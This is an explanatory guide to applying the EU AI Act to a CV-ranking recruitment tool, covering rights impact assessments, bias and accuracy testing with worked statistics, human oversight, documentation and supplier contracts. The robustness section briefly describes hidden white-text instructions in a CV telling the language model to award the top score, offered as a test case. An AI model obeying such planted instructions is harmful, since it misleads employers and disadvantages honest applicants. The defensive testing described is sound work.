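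Under the rules reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment or one from the provider, and it must update the information when it considers that any element has changed. It must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results by submitting a completed template, but it does not need the authority's approval before using the system.

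The Commission published a draft of that template on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office developed it with input from FRA, and its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers could volunteer until 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. The duty to do the assessment applies from 2 December 2027.

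A template makes assessments easier to complete and compare, but a deployer can fill it in without speaking to anyone the system affects. The Act's recitals say only that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. A preprint, *Proposing PaFRIA*, sets out a participatory process for deployers. Consulting people takes time, and a small council may struggle to find applicants willing to help, but applicants may know about problems that the vendor and recruiters have missed.

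Article 27 also has no equivalent of Article 9's acceptability test. The council must describe the risks and say what it will do if they materialise, but the article does not expressly require it to abandon a system whose risks are too high. Other laws, such as anti-discrimination laws, may still prevent the council from using the system.

### Overlap with the data protection impact assessment

Many deployers already know a similar exercise, the data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry one out if its use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Since the European Union amended Article 27 of the AI Act in July 2026, a deployer can refer to or copy in the relevant parts of that assessment where they already meet an obligation under Article 27. The Commission's template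 must allow for this where relevant.

The council could reuse its description of the recruitment process and its list of the people affected, but it should be more careful about reusing the analysis of harm. A data protection assessment is supposed to consider other rights too, but according to the note that Rijo quotes, those rights get limited attention in practice, and the data protection categories obscure the reasoning about them. The council might correctly conclude that it collects CVs lawfully, stores them securely and deletes them on time, yet never check whether the tool ranks women too low.

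DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, shows one way to combine a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) with a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The deployer describes the project, the AI system and the parties once, and considers separately whether each assessment is needed.

The supermarket chain has no duty under Article 27, but it will probably need a data protection impact assessment, because the tool evaluates applicants systematically and the results affect their chances of getting a job. Since that assessment should cover all of the applicants' rights, the chain could use the Article 27 questions in it.

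## Testing data, accuracy, bias and human oversight

After listing the risks to applicants, the CV vendor has to measure them. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train and test a system, Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 14 covers human oversight. None of them sets a figure that a system must reach.

### What the articles require

*Article 10*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the people and places the provider intends the system for. The provider's data practices must cover where the data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, and what the provider assumes it measures. The provider must also look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, act on those it finds, and identify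 gaps in the data.

If a provider develops a system without training a model, these rules cover only its test data. The CV vendor buys a trained model, so it can argue that the rules cover only its 3,600 test applications. That argument would fail if the vendor adjusted the model using customers' past hiring decisions.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy throughout a system's life. The provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

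In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of all predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the word has a broader meaning in the Act. They cite the Commission's request for standards, which describes accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its provider designed it for. No single percentage could measure that capability for both a skin cancer detector and a CV-ranking tool.

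The European standards may not set a number either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe how to choose and check metrics, but to let providers and, ultimately, authorities decide what level is acceptable. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft standard on bias opened for public comment in October. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it is uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

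This flexibility lets a provider choose the test that makes its product look best, so an auditor has to examine the provider's testing choices as well as the results.

### What counts as a correct answer

The CV-screening vendor has to choose a substitute measure of job performance, because nobody can know how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A pathologist, by contrast, can examine a mole and establish whether it is cancerous.

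| Reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Employers' past hiring decisions | They contain any bias the employers had |
| Performance in the job | It exists only for people whom an employer hired |
| Recruiters' fresh judgement against written criteria | Recruiters disagree, and may share a prejudice |

Suppose the vendor chooses new judgements. Two recruiters separately compare each application with the job's written requirements, without seeing the applicant's name or the tool's score, and a third settles disagreements. They find 900 of the 3,600 applicants qualified, 500 of them men and 400 women.

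These judgements are part of the data, and the quality expected of datasets extends to their labels, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, also counts an output as correct when it matches a label that people assigned, but cautions that some labels may be wrong. The auditor should ask how often the vendor's two recruiters disagreed. If they disagreed about one application in six, a difference of one percentage point between two versions of the tool would mean little.

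A vendor's test on applications also misses anyone who never applied, such as a woman who never saw the job advertisement. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way, and Napolitano reports that France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October.

### Metrics and thresholds

A simple accuracy percentage would be misleading for the CV-ranking tool. If the tool shortlisted nobody, it would be right about the 2,700 unqualified applicants and score 75%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a more extreme example, a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well across the whole population without ever detecting it.

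Two other metrics separate the kinds of error. Recall is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists, and precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified. Poor recall denies qualified applicants interviews, while poor precision wastes recruiters' time. Employers will complain about the wasted time because they see the unqualified people on the shortlist but rarely see the qualified people missing from it. The vendor therefore has a commercial reason to favour precision.

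Many developers combine precision and recall in an F1-score, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A tool with 90% recall and 60% precision scores 72%, and so does a tool with 60% recall and 90% precision, although the second misses four times as many qualified people. Reporting precision and recall separately shows this difference, but the vendor then has to set a minimum for each.

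The vendor also has to choose a cut-off, the score at which an applicant joins the shortlist. A lower cut-off shortlists more qualified applicants, but it also gives recruiters more applications from unqualified people to read. The vendor should test the cut-off its customers use, or a range of cut-offs if customers can change it.

The vendor must separately decide how well the tool has to perform before release. If it compares the tool with people, it must choose whether the standard is an average recruiter or the best one. The standard also depends on the tool's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a system replacing dermatologists' check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to do as well. If employers read only the shortlist, the CV-ranking tool replaces a recruiter's first reading, so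 the vendor should at least compare it with recruiters working on the same applications, though matching them is not enough if they discriminate.

The vendor needs a limit on each group's miss rate and another on the gap between groups, and Article 9 requires it to set both before testing.

### Is the gap between men and women real?

Here a "miss" is a qualified applicant whom the tool leaves off the shortlist.

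| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Qualified | 500 | 400 |
| Missed | 60 | 80 |
| Miss rate | 12% | 20% |

The gap is 8 percentage points. Another set of applicants would have given a somewhat different figure, so the vendor calculates a 95% confidence interval. If it repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. The usual approximation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the gap varies from sample to sample:

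√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 500 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0247

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 4.8 percentage points on either side of the measured gap, so the interval runs from about 3.2 to 12.8 points. Because the interval excludes zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Whether the tool passes depends on a rule the vendor should have written beforehand. Suppose the rule set a limit of 5 points. The measured gap is larger than that, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of 4 points. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit would give the vendor a reason to test more people. Blocking the release only if the whole interval lies above the limit would reward poor testing, because a test with fewer women has a wider interval and is easier to pass.

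The interval accounts only for chance in the sample, not for mistakes by the recruiters who judged the applications or for differences between a customer's applicants and those in the test set. The formula also assumes that the applications are independent, so if some people applied for several jobs, the vendor should treat each person's applications as a group. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise a similar problem with several photographs of one patient, and suggest that splitting the data by patient may give a better idea of performance on new patients.

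For metrics without a simple formula, developers often use bootstrapping. They draw many new samples from the test set, recalculate the metric for each, and see how much it varies.

An auditor should ask for the counts behind any percentage. Describing the same 140 people, a vendor could truthfully say that its tool finds 88% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women, or that it misses qualified women two-thirds more often than qualified men. New York City's bias audits compare groups by selection rate, which doesn't account for who was qualified.

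### Small groups

Suppose the test set includes 25 qualified people with a particular disability, and the tool misses 5 of them. The miss rate is 20%, the same as for women, but the same approximate method gives an interval of 4% to 36%. The tool might miss this group less often than it misses men, or three times as often, and the vendor can't tell which from this test.

The approximation is also unreliable for so few people. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from about 9% to 39% and leaves the same uncertainty. To measure a 20% miss rate to within 5 percentage points, the vendor would need about 246 qualified people from the group. If a quarter of applicants are qualified, as in its test set, it would need nearly 1,000 applications.

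A vendor might report "no significant difference" for the 25 people. This would be true but misleading, because the test could have missed a large difference. The report should give the interval and say the result is inconclusive.

Groups defined by a combination of characteristics are even smaller. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the training and test data. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, stratifying by sex, ethnicity, age and outcome together requires either a very large dataset or a compromise. The compromise often preserves the proportions of women and of black people but not the proportion of black women, so the test can give a poor estimate of how the system treats black women.

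Testing many groups also makes chance findings more likely. In 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level, about one will look significant even if the tool treats everyone alike. The vendor should choose its main comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result on new data.

### When a provider may use sensitive data

To look for ethnic bias in real applications, the vendor has to know or estimate the applicants' ethnic origin. The GDPR restricts the use of ethnic origin and other "special categories" of personal data, including health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing men and women needs only an ordinary legal basis.

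Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026 in place of Article 10(5), lets the provider of a high-risk system use special categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes.
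- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The vendor should therefore begin with invented CVs. It could create pairs that are identical except for the names, each common in a different ethnic group, and compare the scores. This would show whether the tool reacts to names, but not how it treats real differences between applicants' careers, such as foreign qualifications. If the vendor needs to test for that and can explain why invented CVs are not enough, it has a better case for asking real applicants about their ethnic origin.

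The ban on sharing complicates outside audits. An independent auditor is arguably another party, so the vendor may have to run the auditor's analysis itself and hand over only the totals, in which case the auditor can't check the individual records. Because of the duty to delete, the vendor may also need to collect new data to test a later version.

The amendment gives deployers, and providers of other AI systems and models, the same permission under the same safeguards, but Article 4a does not require them to look for bias. An employer could use the permission to check whether the way its recruiters use the rankings disadvantages an ethnic group. Article 4a already applies, so the CV vendor can start testing before the high-risk rules take effect.

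### Robustness, security and language models

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. To check that incidental details don't affect a candidate's score, the vendor can submit the same CV as a PDF, a Word file and a scan, add a few spelling mistakes, and measure how much the score changes. It should also check what recruiters see when the supplier's language model is unavailable. An unranked list with a clear warning would be safer than an outdated ranking.

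Systems that keep learning after release need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If recruiters mostly interviewed people the tool had ranked highly, and the tool then learned from whom they interviewed, it would be learning from its own earlier rankings.

Article 15 also covers deliberate attacks, including corrupting training data or model components, designing inputs to cause mistakes, and trying to extract confidential information. An applicant could use hidden white text on a CV's white background to instruct the language model to award the highest score. The vendor can put such instructions in test CVs and check whether the ranking changes.

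The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements and may already apply to some of this work. The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment that a high-risk system covered by that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it meets the law's own cybersecurity conditions. The vendor still has to show that the system is accurate and robust.

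How much an auditor can see inside the tool depends on how it matches people to jobs. Punzi and colleagues describe three approaches. Older systems compare weighted keywords, so it is fairly easy to see why a CV scored well. Others convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the lists are. The newest use a large language model for the entire matching process, and the vendor may know little about that model's training data.

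A language model may also give the same CV different scores on different runs or after a small change to the vendor's instructions. The vendor should therefore score each CV several times and report how much the scores vary. The vendor should use unpublished CVs, since the model may have seen public ones in training. The results apply only to the model version and instructions that the vendor tested.

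Applicants use language models too. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that this preference was independent of the candidates' quality, so a qualified person might lose an interview because of their choice of writing assistant. The vendor could test for this preference by having several models rewrite the same CVs without changing the facts, then comparing the scores with those for the originals.

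### A self-certified emotion-recognition system

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald's *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026) applies many of these tests to the AI system in RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's expression and the film changes in response. They rebuilt the system's software, which classifies facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and assessed it with the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue.

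The catalogue, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, is a detailed questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Autischer and colleagues assessed only reliability and fairness. They lacked the time to examine other dimensions that also carried medium risk.

The rebuilt original model was right 53.88% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing among four emotions. Its average confidence in its answers was also low, at about 27%, barely above the 25% that equal probabilities for all four emotions would have given. The images came with no information about the people in them, so nobody could compare results across demographic groups.

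The researchers added a third set of images, enlarged the model from about 1,700 parameters to more than 300,000, and trained it on variations such as poor lighting and covered hair. They used software to estimate each person's race, sex and age group, then repeated the assessment.

| Measure | Original | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
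| Accuracy for women / men | No data | 69.78% / 66.22% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | No data | 7.85 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | No data | 45.61% |

The improved system passed its 60% accuracy target, and Autischer and colleagues concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions. The assessment helped them find and correct faults that the accuracy figure did not show.

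The result is weaker evidence that the system is good enough. The two accuracy figures come from different image collections, so part of the improvement may be due to the new test data. If the 78.7% confidence figure is an average over all predictions, the model is now overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time. The group results depend on software's guesses about people's race and age, which can be wrong. The labels describe people's expressions in photographs, which may differ from what they felt.

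The researchers themselves also judged the gaps acceptable. Their largest racial gap, 7.85 points, is almost the same size as the gap between men and women in the CV-ranking tool, although the two measure different errors. They accepted the poor result for people over 70 because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the problem would have to be solved before certification for other uses.

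The exercise also could not establish legal conformity, as Autischer and colleagues acknowledge. The catalogue predates the final AI Act and is not a harmonised standard, and even a perfect score in all six dimensions would not have replaced a notified body's assessment.

### Do reviewers catch the tool's errors?

Vendors often answer doubts about accuracy by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone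 acts on it.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from checklists to experiments. A checklist can show that the CV-ranking tool has an override button and that the manual mentions automation bias. The vendor needs an experiment to learn whether recruiters notice a wrong ranking, and the experiment, according to the paper, takes substantial expertise in user studies.

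The vendor could test human oversight using the applications of the 140 qualified applicants its tool missed. It could mix these with correctly ranked applications and give them to recruiters who don't know which rankings are wrong. A second group of recruiters would judge the same applications without the tool. The vendor would record how many errors each group caught, how many correct rankings the first group wrongly overturned, and how long each group took.

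An audit of human oversight should report results separately for men and women. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, recommends checking whether reviewers defer to a system more for some groups than for others. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 60 of 500 qualified men and 80 of 400 qualified women, and recruiters reinstate half of those men but only a quarter of those women. The miss rate falls from 12% to 6% for men and from 20% to 15% for women. Both groups benefit, but the gap between them grows from 8 percentage points to 9.

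*Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If an employer's recruiters read only the shortlist, they will rescue none of the 140, however competent they are. The vendor could address this by adding a random sample of low-ranked applicants to each batch, without marking them.

Experiments confirm that over-reliance can be a serious problem, though the best figures come from medicine. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans with and without AI assistance, in random order. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This share doesn't show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether the AI helped them overall. Recruiters may also behave differently from clinicians, because they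 seldom learn that they rejected the wrong person.

*Resume-ing Control* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which, according to its title, biased recommendations from language models altered people's decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found more encouraging results when it compared recruiters searching a real platform's CV database, automated matching, and a combination of the two. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. The study measured the lists as a whole, not how often recruiters caught the AI's mistakes.

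More time for checking should help, but there is little direct evidence on how much. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts, some of which contained one planted error. The reviewer caught none of the errors when it could not look up any figures, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each percentage comes from only 25 faulty drafts, so the difference between one lookup and three could be chance. The experiment is not direct evidence about human reviewers, but it is relevant to a vendor that plans to have one AI model check another.

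An employer can monitor its reviewers after the trial. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software development, suggests regularly planting known faults and comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate. A recruiter who never overrides a tool that is known to make errors is not really reviewing its output. But a high override rate does not prove that oversight is good. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites research on 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made exceptions to hiring recommendations more often made worse hires on average. The employer therefore has to check whether the overrides were right.

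The same software paper recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. The CV vendor could build this in by hiding the score until the recruiter has read the CV and given a provisional answer, but employers would lose some of the time saving they are paying for.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A vendor can design the screen but does not control recruiters' workload, so an employer should repeat the vendor's trial with its own recruiters on an ordinary working day. A catch rate measured when each recruiter had 30 applications to read is a poor guide to the rate when each has 300.

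## Technical documentation, supplier evidence and the declaration

The vendor's risk register and test results become legal evidence when the vendor adds them to its technical documentation, the file that must show that the CV-ranking tool meets the Section 2 requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must draw up this file before the first sale and keep it up to date. An authority may first ask for it years later, when the engineers who ran the tests have left and the supplier has withdrawn the language model. The file must therefore make sense to someone who has never seen the tool.

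### The nine parts of Annex IV

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. The last column below applies them to the CV-ranking tool.

| Part | Contents | What a reviewer should be able to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, software and hardware, user interface, instructions | Which product the file covers, and whether customers use that version |
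| 2. Development | Design choices, architecture, bought-in models, data, oversight, tests, security | How a CV becomes a score, and whether the tests could have exposed a serious fault |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable side effects | For whom the tool works badly, and what recruiters must do about it |
| 4. Metrics | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the vendor reports miss rates and not just overall accuracy |
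| 5. Risk management | The Article 9 system | Which measure deals with each serious risk, and who accepted the remainder |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the system's life | Whether the evidence still fits the tool after each change |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards, or the provider's own solutions | How the vendor meets each requirement that has no standard |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Who signed, when, and for which system |
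| 9. Monitoring | The plan for checking performance after release | How the vendor would notice that the tool had got worse |

The second part is usually the hardest to write. It must explain what the system optimises for and which trade-offs the provider made between requirements. The vendor did not train its model, so it has little to report about training data, but it must describe how it used and adapted the model it bought.

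This part must also include "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". If the vendor ran its bias test four times and filed only the fourth report, the file would be incomplete even if that report were accurate. A reviewer can look for missing reports by comparing the filed reports with the test logs, which Annex IV also requires.

### Linking a claim to its evidence

A file can contain all nine parts and still be nearly impossible to check, because the reader can't tell which test supports which statement. The vendor can solve this with a table that has one row for each claim. The Act doesn't require such a table, but it saves the reviewer from having to reconstruct the links. Here is one complete row, turned on its side to fit the page:

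| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Article 9: test against thresholds set in advance. Article 10: examine data for bias likely to lead to discrimination |
| Claim | The miss rates for qualified men and qualified women differ by no more than 5 percentage points |
| Evidence | Signed bias test report on 3,600 applications. The tool missed 60 of 500 qualified men (12%) and 80 of 400 qualified women (20%). Gap: 8 points; 95% confidence interval: about 3.2 to 12.8 |
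| Version | Release number of the tool, dated release of the language model, version of the vendor's instructions to the model, shortlist cut-off |
| Responsible person | The lead engineer ran the test; the compliance manager checked it and decides on release |
| Conclusion | The evidence does not support the claim. The vendor may not release this version until it has corrected the scoring and repeated the test |

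An unfavourable row like this one belongs in the file. After the vendor corrects the scoring, it should add a new row and keep the old one so that a reviewer can see what changed. The reviewer should also trace each test report to the claims that rely on it, because a report that no row mentions may contain a result the vendor would rather not discuss.

The version entry can be wrong without anyone noticing. Some suppliers offer a model under a fixed name, such as "latest", and later replace the model behind it. The test report and the tool on sale then list two different models under the same name. The vendor should buy a dated release if the supplier offers one. Otherwise, the vendor can score the same small set of CVs every day and investigate any sudden change in the scores.

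Another common fault is citing a policy as proof of what people did. If the row on human oversight cites a policy of training every customer's recruiters, the vendor needs attendance records to show that the training took place, and results from a trial with recruiters to show that it worked.

In some rows, the only evidence is the supplier's brochure. A supplier may truthfully advertise low bias after testing its model on general questions, but those results are weak evidence of how the model scores CVs under the vendor's instructions. The brochure can help explain why the vendor chose the model, but the claim about the tool needs evidence from testing the tool itself.

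### Instructions for use and logs

Employers will mostly see the instructions for use, not the technical file. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must cover the following:

- the provider's contact details and the system's intended purpose
- its expected accuracy, robustness and security, and what could reduce them
- known or foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
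- how to interpret the output and oversee the system
- changes the provider planned at the time of the first assessment
- the resources and maintenance the system needs, and how to collect its logs

Providers must also report performance for particular groups "when appropriate". A recruitment vendor would struggle to argue that reporting by group is inappropriate. In the test above, the tool missed 140 of 900 qualified applicants, or about 15.6%. An employer that saw only this overall figure would not learn that the tool missed women more often.

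The instructions must be clear to the people who use them. The vendor can check this by giving the instructions to a recruiter who has never used the tool, then asking what a particular score means and when to distrust it.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published practical guides and checklists that can help with drafting. Its transparency guide matches the Act's articles to sections of the guide, then deals separately with design, the instructions and specific information such as contact details. A vendor could organise its own review in the same way. A vendor using a checklist should record the location of the evidence beside each tick, because a tick alone shows only that someone considered the question.

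Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and supervise its daily use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out what to record.

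appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and changes made by users. For each application, the CV vendor could record a reference number, the time, the versions of the tool and model, the score, the rank and any warning about an unreadable CV. A reference number is better than another copy of the CV, because every copy adds to the personal data the employer has to protect.

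These entries would show what the tool did but not how the recruiter used it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes this objection to current logging practice, arguing that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a list of inputs and outputs does not capture. The vendor could also log whether the recruiter opened the CV before seeing the score, what they first decided, and whether and why they changed their mind. Employers should tell recruiters about this logging, since it also monitors their work.

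### Keeping the file for ten years

Article 18, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the provider to keep its documents available to authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market. These include the technical documentation, the quality management documents, any decisions by a notified body and the declaration of conformity. If the vendor first sells the tool in December 2027, it must keep them until at least December 2037. Counting from the last sale of each version would be safer.

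The minimum retention period for logs is only six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant complains after eight months, the vendor may still have its test reports, but the record of how the tool scored the applicant's CV may have been deleted. Before setting a deletion date, an employer should therefore consider how long applicants have to bring a discrimination claim.

The ten-year rule covers documents and doesn't permit the vendor to keep 3,600 people's CVs for a decade. Data protection law still limits how long it can keep them, and the vendor must delete any sensitive data it used for bias testing under Article 4a. It should keep the test code, settings, totals and, where the law allows, each application's score under a code number. Nobody can rerun the original test once the supplier has withdrawn the model, so these records may be all an inspector can check.

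The Commission does not appear to have issued the simplified documentation form for smaller companies by early December 2026. "Small mid-caps", which have just outgrown that category, may also use the form. The 2026 amendment requires any company choosing the simplified option to use the Commission's form, so the vendor cannot design its own shorter version. For now, the vendor should work through the full annex and keep each part brief.

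### What the vendor needs from its supplier

The vendor has to document a tool whose most important component belongs to another company. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documentation to companies that build the model into their systems or intend to, so the vendor can ask for it before signing a contract. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and licence, and the type and origin of its training data.

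Punzi and colleagues point out that Annex XII is only a subset of Annex XI, the fuller documentation that developers prepare for the AI Office and national authorities. Annex XI includes details of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. These details would help the vendor explain its tool, but Article 53 doesn't entitle the vendor to see them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard Model Documentation Form for signatories to fill in. Developers that signed the code also agreed to answer requests for further information that a system's provider needs, normally within 14 days. Punzi and colleagues consider the code inadequate because it is voluntary and goes little beyond the two annexes.

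Article 25(4) could fill the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of anything built into it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and to punish breaches. The final amendment added AI models to the list in Article 25(4) and made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) subject to fines. Both companies must make the agreement, so a provider that never asked for one is also in breach.

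Article 25 applies to recruitment tools only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the vendor has to negotiate for anything beyond the Article 53 documents.

| What to obtain | Why the vendor needs it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable uses | If the supplier forbids recruitment, the vendor needs another model | Article 53 documents |
| Type and origin of training data | They suggest which languages and careers the model may handle badly | Article 53 documents |
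| Detailed failures and bias test results | They show which further tests to run | Written agreement |
| A fixed version, and notice before its withdrawal | Test reports stay valid, and there is time to test a replacement | Written agreement |
| Permission and capacity for testing | The vendor must score thousands of CVs, several times each | Written agreement |
| Help with incidents and inspections | Only the supplier can investigate a fault inside the model | Written agreement |

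The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it had not yet done so. They mention two other starting points: model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers may stop offering their products for high-risk uses, including valuable ones such as medical treatment, if they consider the demands on them uncertain or excessive. Schnurr therefore recommends flexible principles with worked examples. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com, although the views are Schnurr's own. The risk of losing a supplier is still realistic for a vendor with 60 staff, which has little bargaining power over a large model developer.

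The vendor may also have no contract with the model's developer if it uses the model through a cloud company. It should then ask the cloud company to pass its questions to the developer and send back the answers. Schnurr's hardest case is an AI agent that calls web services while it works. A search engine's provider may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and offering the search engine for free doesn't qualify it for the exemption for open-source tools. The CV vendor can avoid this problem by not letting its tool search the web.

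Article 25(2) applies instead when someone else takes over as the provider of an existing system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The vendor could claim this help if it had built its tool on a finished office assistant, unless the assistant's provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

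The vendor would also owe this help to an employer that retrained the ranking tool so extensively that the employer became its new provider. A disclaimer probably wouldn't remove this duty, because the exception is for providers that forbid customers to change a system into a high-risk one, and the ranking tool is already high-risk.

### When the supplier refuses

If a supplier refuses to provide evidence, the vendor still has to meet the same standard. The vendor should put its request in writing, explain which requirement each item relates to, and keep the reply. If a developer withholds documents that Article 53 requires, the vendor can complain to the AI Office.

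Suppliers will often cite trade secrets. Article 25(5) expressly protects these for the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3. It does not mention paragraph 4, but Schnurr notes that a recital also calls for their protection. The vendor can suggest a compromise, such as a confidential summary, a supervised testing session or a report from an expert both companies trust.

A supplier's refusal to share information matters less if the vendor can find the answer by testing. The vendor can measure how the model scores men's and women's CVs without knowing how the developer trained it, but no test can show whether the supplier will replace the model next week. A vendor could therefore accept some secrecy about training, but shouldn't accept a contract that allows unannounced changes.

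If an essential gap remains, the vendor has to change models, narrow the tool's purpose or keep the tool off the market. Using a model that the vendor can download and run itself solves the problem of unannounced changes and, according to Punzi and colleagues, allows additional tests, such as measuring which features affect a score most. Such a model doesn't necessarily come with better documents, because Article 53 exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties. Article 25(4) still requires an agreement with their suppliers.

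### Guiding questions and generated requirements

Two studies from November 2026 can help fill in the requirement and evidence columns. Punzi and colleagues produced a toolkit for recruitment systems that use another company's language model. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 guiding questions, with 1 to 22 per item.

One question is which features of a candidate the developers assume will predict job performance. Suitable evidence includes the instructions given to the model and "ablation tests", in which developers remove one feature from a CV and measure how the score changes. Another question is whether the developers can see the whole calculation, including the parts that other companies' components perform. A vendor that uses a supplier's closed model may have to answer no, and should then request the information listed in the supplier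 table above.

The questions are specific enough to use, but at half an hour each, they would take one person about six working weeks. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the toolkit with users, and no job applicants took part in its design. One question still refers to Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment replaced with Article 4a, so a vendor should check each item against the current law.

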